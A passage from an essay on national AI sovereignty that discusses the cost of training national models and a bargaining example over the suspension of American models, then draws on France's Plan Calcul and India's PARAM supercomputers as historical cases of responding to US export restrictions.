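The strategy does not include training a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and Woodward and Rogoyski say a determined country "can always build last year's model". After two years, matching today's best model would take an eighth of the computing, but the leading developers would have better models by then.

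Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, thinks such a model is worth having. He told the Lords that the institute could lead the training of a British one for millions of pounds. This is compatible with Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, because a useful national model can be much smaller than Fable. A model of that size would help a ministry through a suspension, but it would not replace Mythos for finding software flaws.

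Woodward and Rogoyski define sovereignty as control over particular things, such as data, which law applies to a system, or whether it keeps running, rather than as self-sufficiency. By this definition, a country can be sovereign in how it uses AI while buying nearly all of its hardware abroad. That is a realistic goal for public services, but Washington would still control new chips. Their cost estimates are rough and cover only essential services, not a whole economy.

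In the bargaining example, suppose failed tax talks have a one-in-two chance of leading to the suspension of American models, which would cost the buyer 20 units and the United States 5. The buyer then gets 46.25. If an open-weight fallback prevents 60 per cent of the damage, the buyer's loss from a suspension falls to 8 and it gets 49.25. If Washington refused chips instead, the fallback would help the buyer little, because it runs on the same chips.

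### France, Control Data and the Plan Calcul

France tried to escape American control of computing in the 1960s. Its atomic energy commission wanted a Control Data 6600, the fastest computer in the world when it came out in 1964, for work that included designing a hydrogen bomb. France was a NATO ally, but President Lyndon Johnson had ordered officials in April 1964 not to help it develop nuclear warheads or the missiles to carry them. The US government refused to license the computer for the nuclear programme, although French companies could still buy most American machines.

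In July 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. Its reasons included the refusal and the 1964 takeover of Bull, France's leading computer maker, by the American company General Electric. The government set up a company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and a research institute that is now called Inria.

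Even with CII, France relied on American technology. CII's first large computer was an American design built under licence. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, before CII had anything to match the Control Data machine, so neither the refusal nor the plan determined whether it got one. In 1975 the government gave up on a European computer partnership with Siemens and Philips and arranged for CII to merge with Honeywell-Bull, in which the American company Honeywell had a large stake.

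France's terms did improve. In the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon's administration began secretly helping France with its missiles, and later with its nuclear weapons. Relations had recovered after de Gaulle left office in 1969, and Nixon and his advisers thought a stronger French force would be useful against the Soviet Union. Once the US was willing to help with the missiles, it had little reason to withhold the computers. The Plan Calcul may have reminded US officials that refusals create competitors, but the change in American strategy is enough to explain the better terms.

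### India's Cray and the PARAM machines

In the 1980s India, a US partner without a defence treaty, asked for a powerful Cray supercomputer, partly for scientific research. The US government worried that India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, might use the machine to design nuclear weapons. It also worried that India might let the Soviet Union, which supplied many of India's arms, learn from the machine. After long negotiations, the United States approved a less powerful Cray in 1987 for weather forecasting, with restrictions on its use and American supervision.

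The next year the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. The centre completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its engineers could not make a single processor as fast as Cray's, so they linked many ordinary ones and divided each problem among them. The processors came from Inmos, a company founded in Britain. The project cost a modest sum, and India sold some of the machines abroad.

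PARAM was one example of why the old US limits on computer exports no longer worked, but Washington would probably have had to raise them without it. Ordinary processors were improving quickly everywhere, and American companies were complaining about lost sales. Many Indians credit PARAM with persuading Washington to relax its controls, and the timing offers some support, since President Bill Clinton's administration allowed exports of much faster computers in 1995. But the administration put India in the same group as Pakistan, China and Russia, which suggests that India's own programme had earned it no special treatment.

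India's position then worsened in 1998, when it tested nuclear weapons and the United States responded by restricting exports to a long list of Indian laboratories and companies, although India could by then build its own supercomputers. The lasting improvement came after 2004, when the two governments negotiated a closer partnership and a civil nuclear agreement. Washington wanted India's help in balancing China, which mattered much more to it than computer sales.

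PARAM still gave India benefits that a better export licence could not have: Indian scientists could use the machines for work that the Cray's conditions ruled out, and the country trained engineers who went on to build larger ones. India also had less to lose in negotiations if Washington refused it another supercomputer, although Washington didn't offer better terms in return.

The method would be harder to repeat with AI. India's engineers avoided the limit on supercomputers by combining processors they could buy freely, but the United States now controls exports of the individual AI chips from which a country would build a large system. In 2020 the same Indian centre introduced PARAM Siddhi-AI, an AI supercomputer built with Nvidia chips.
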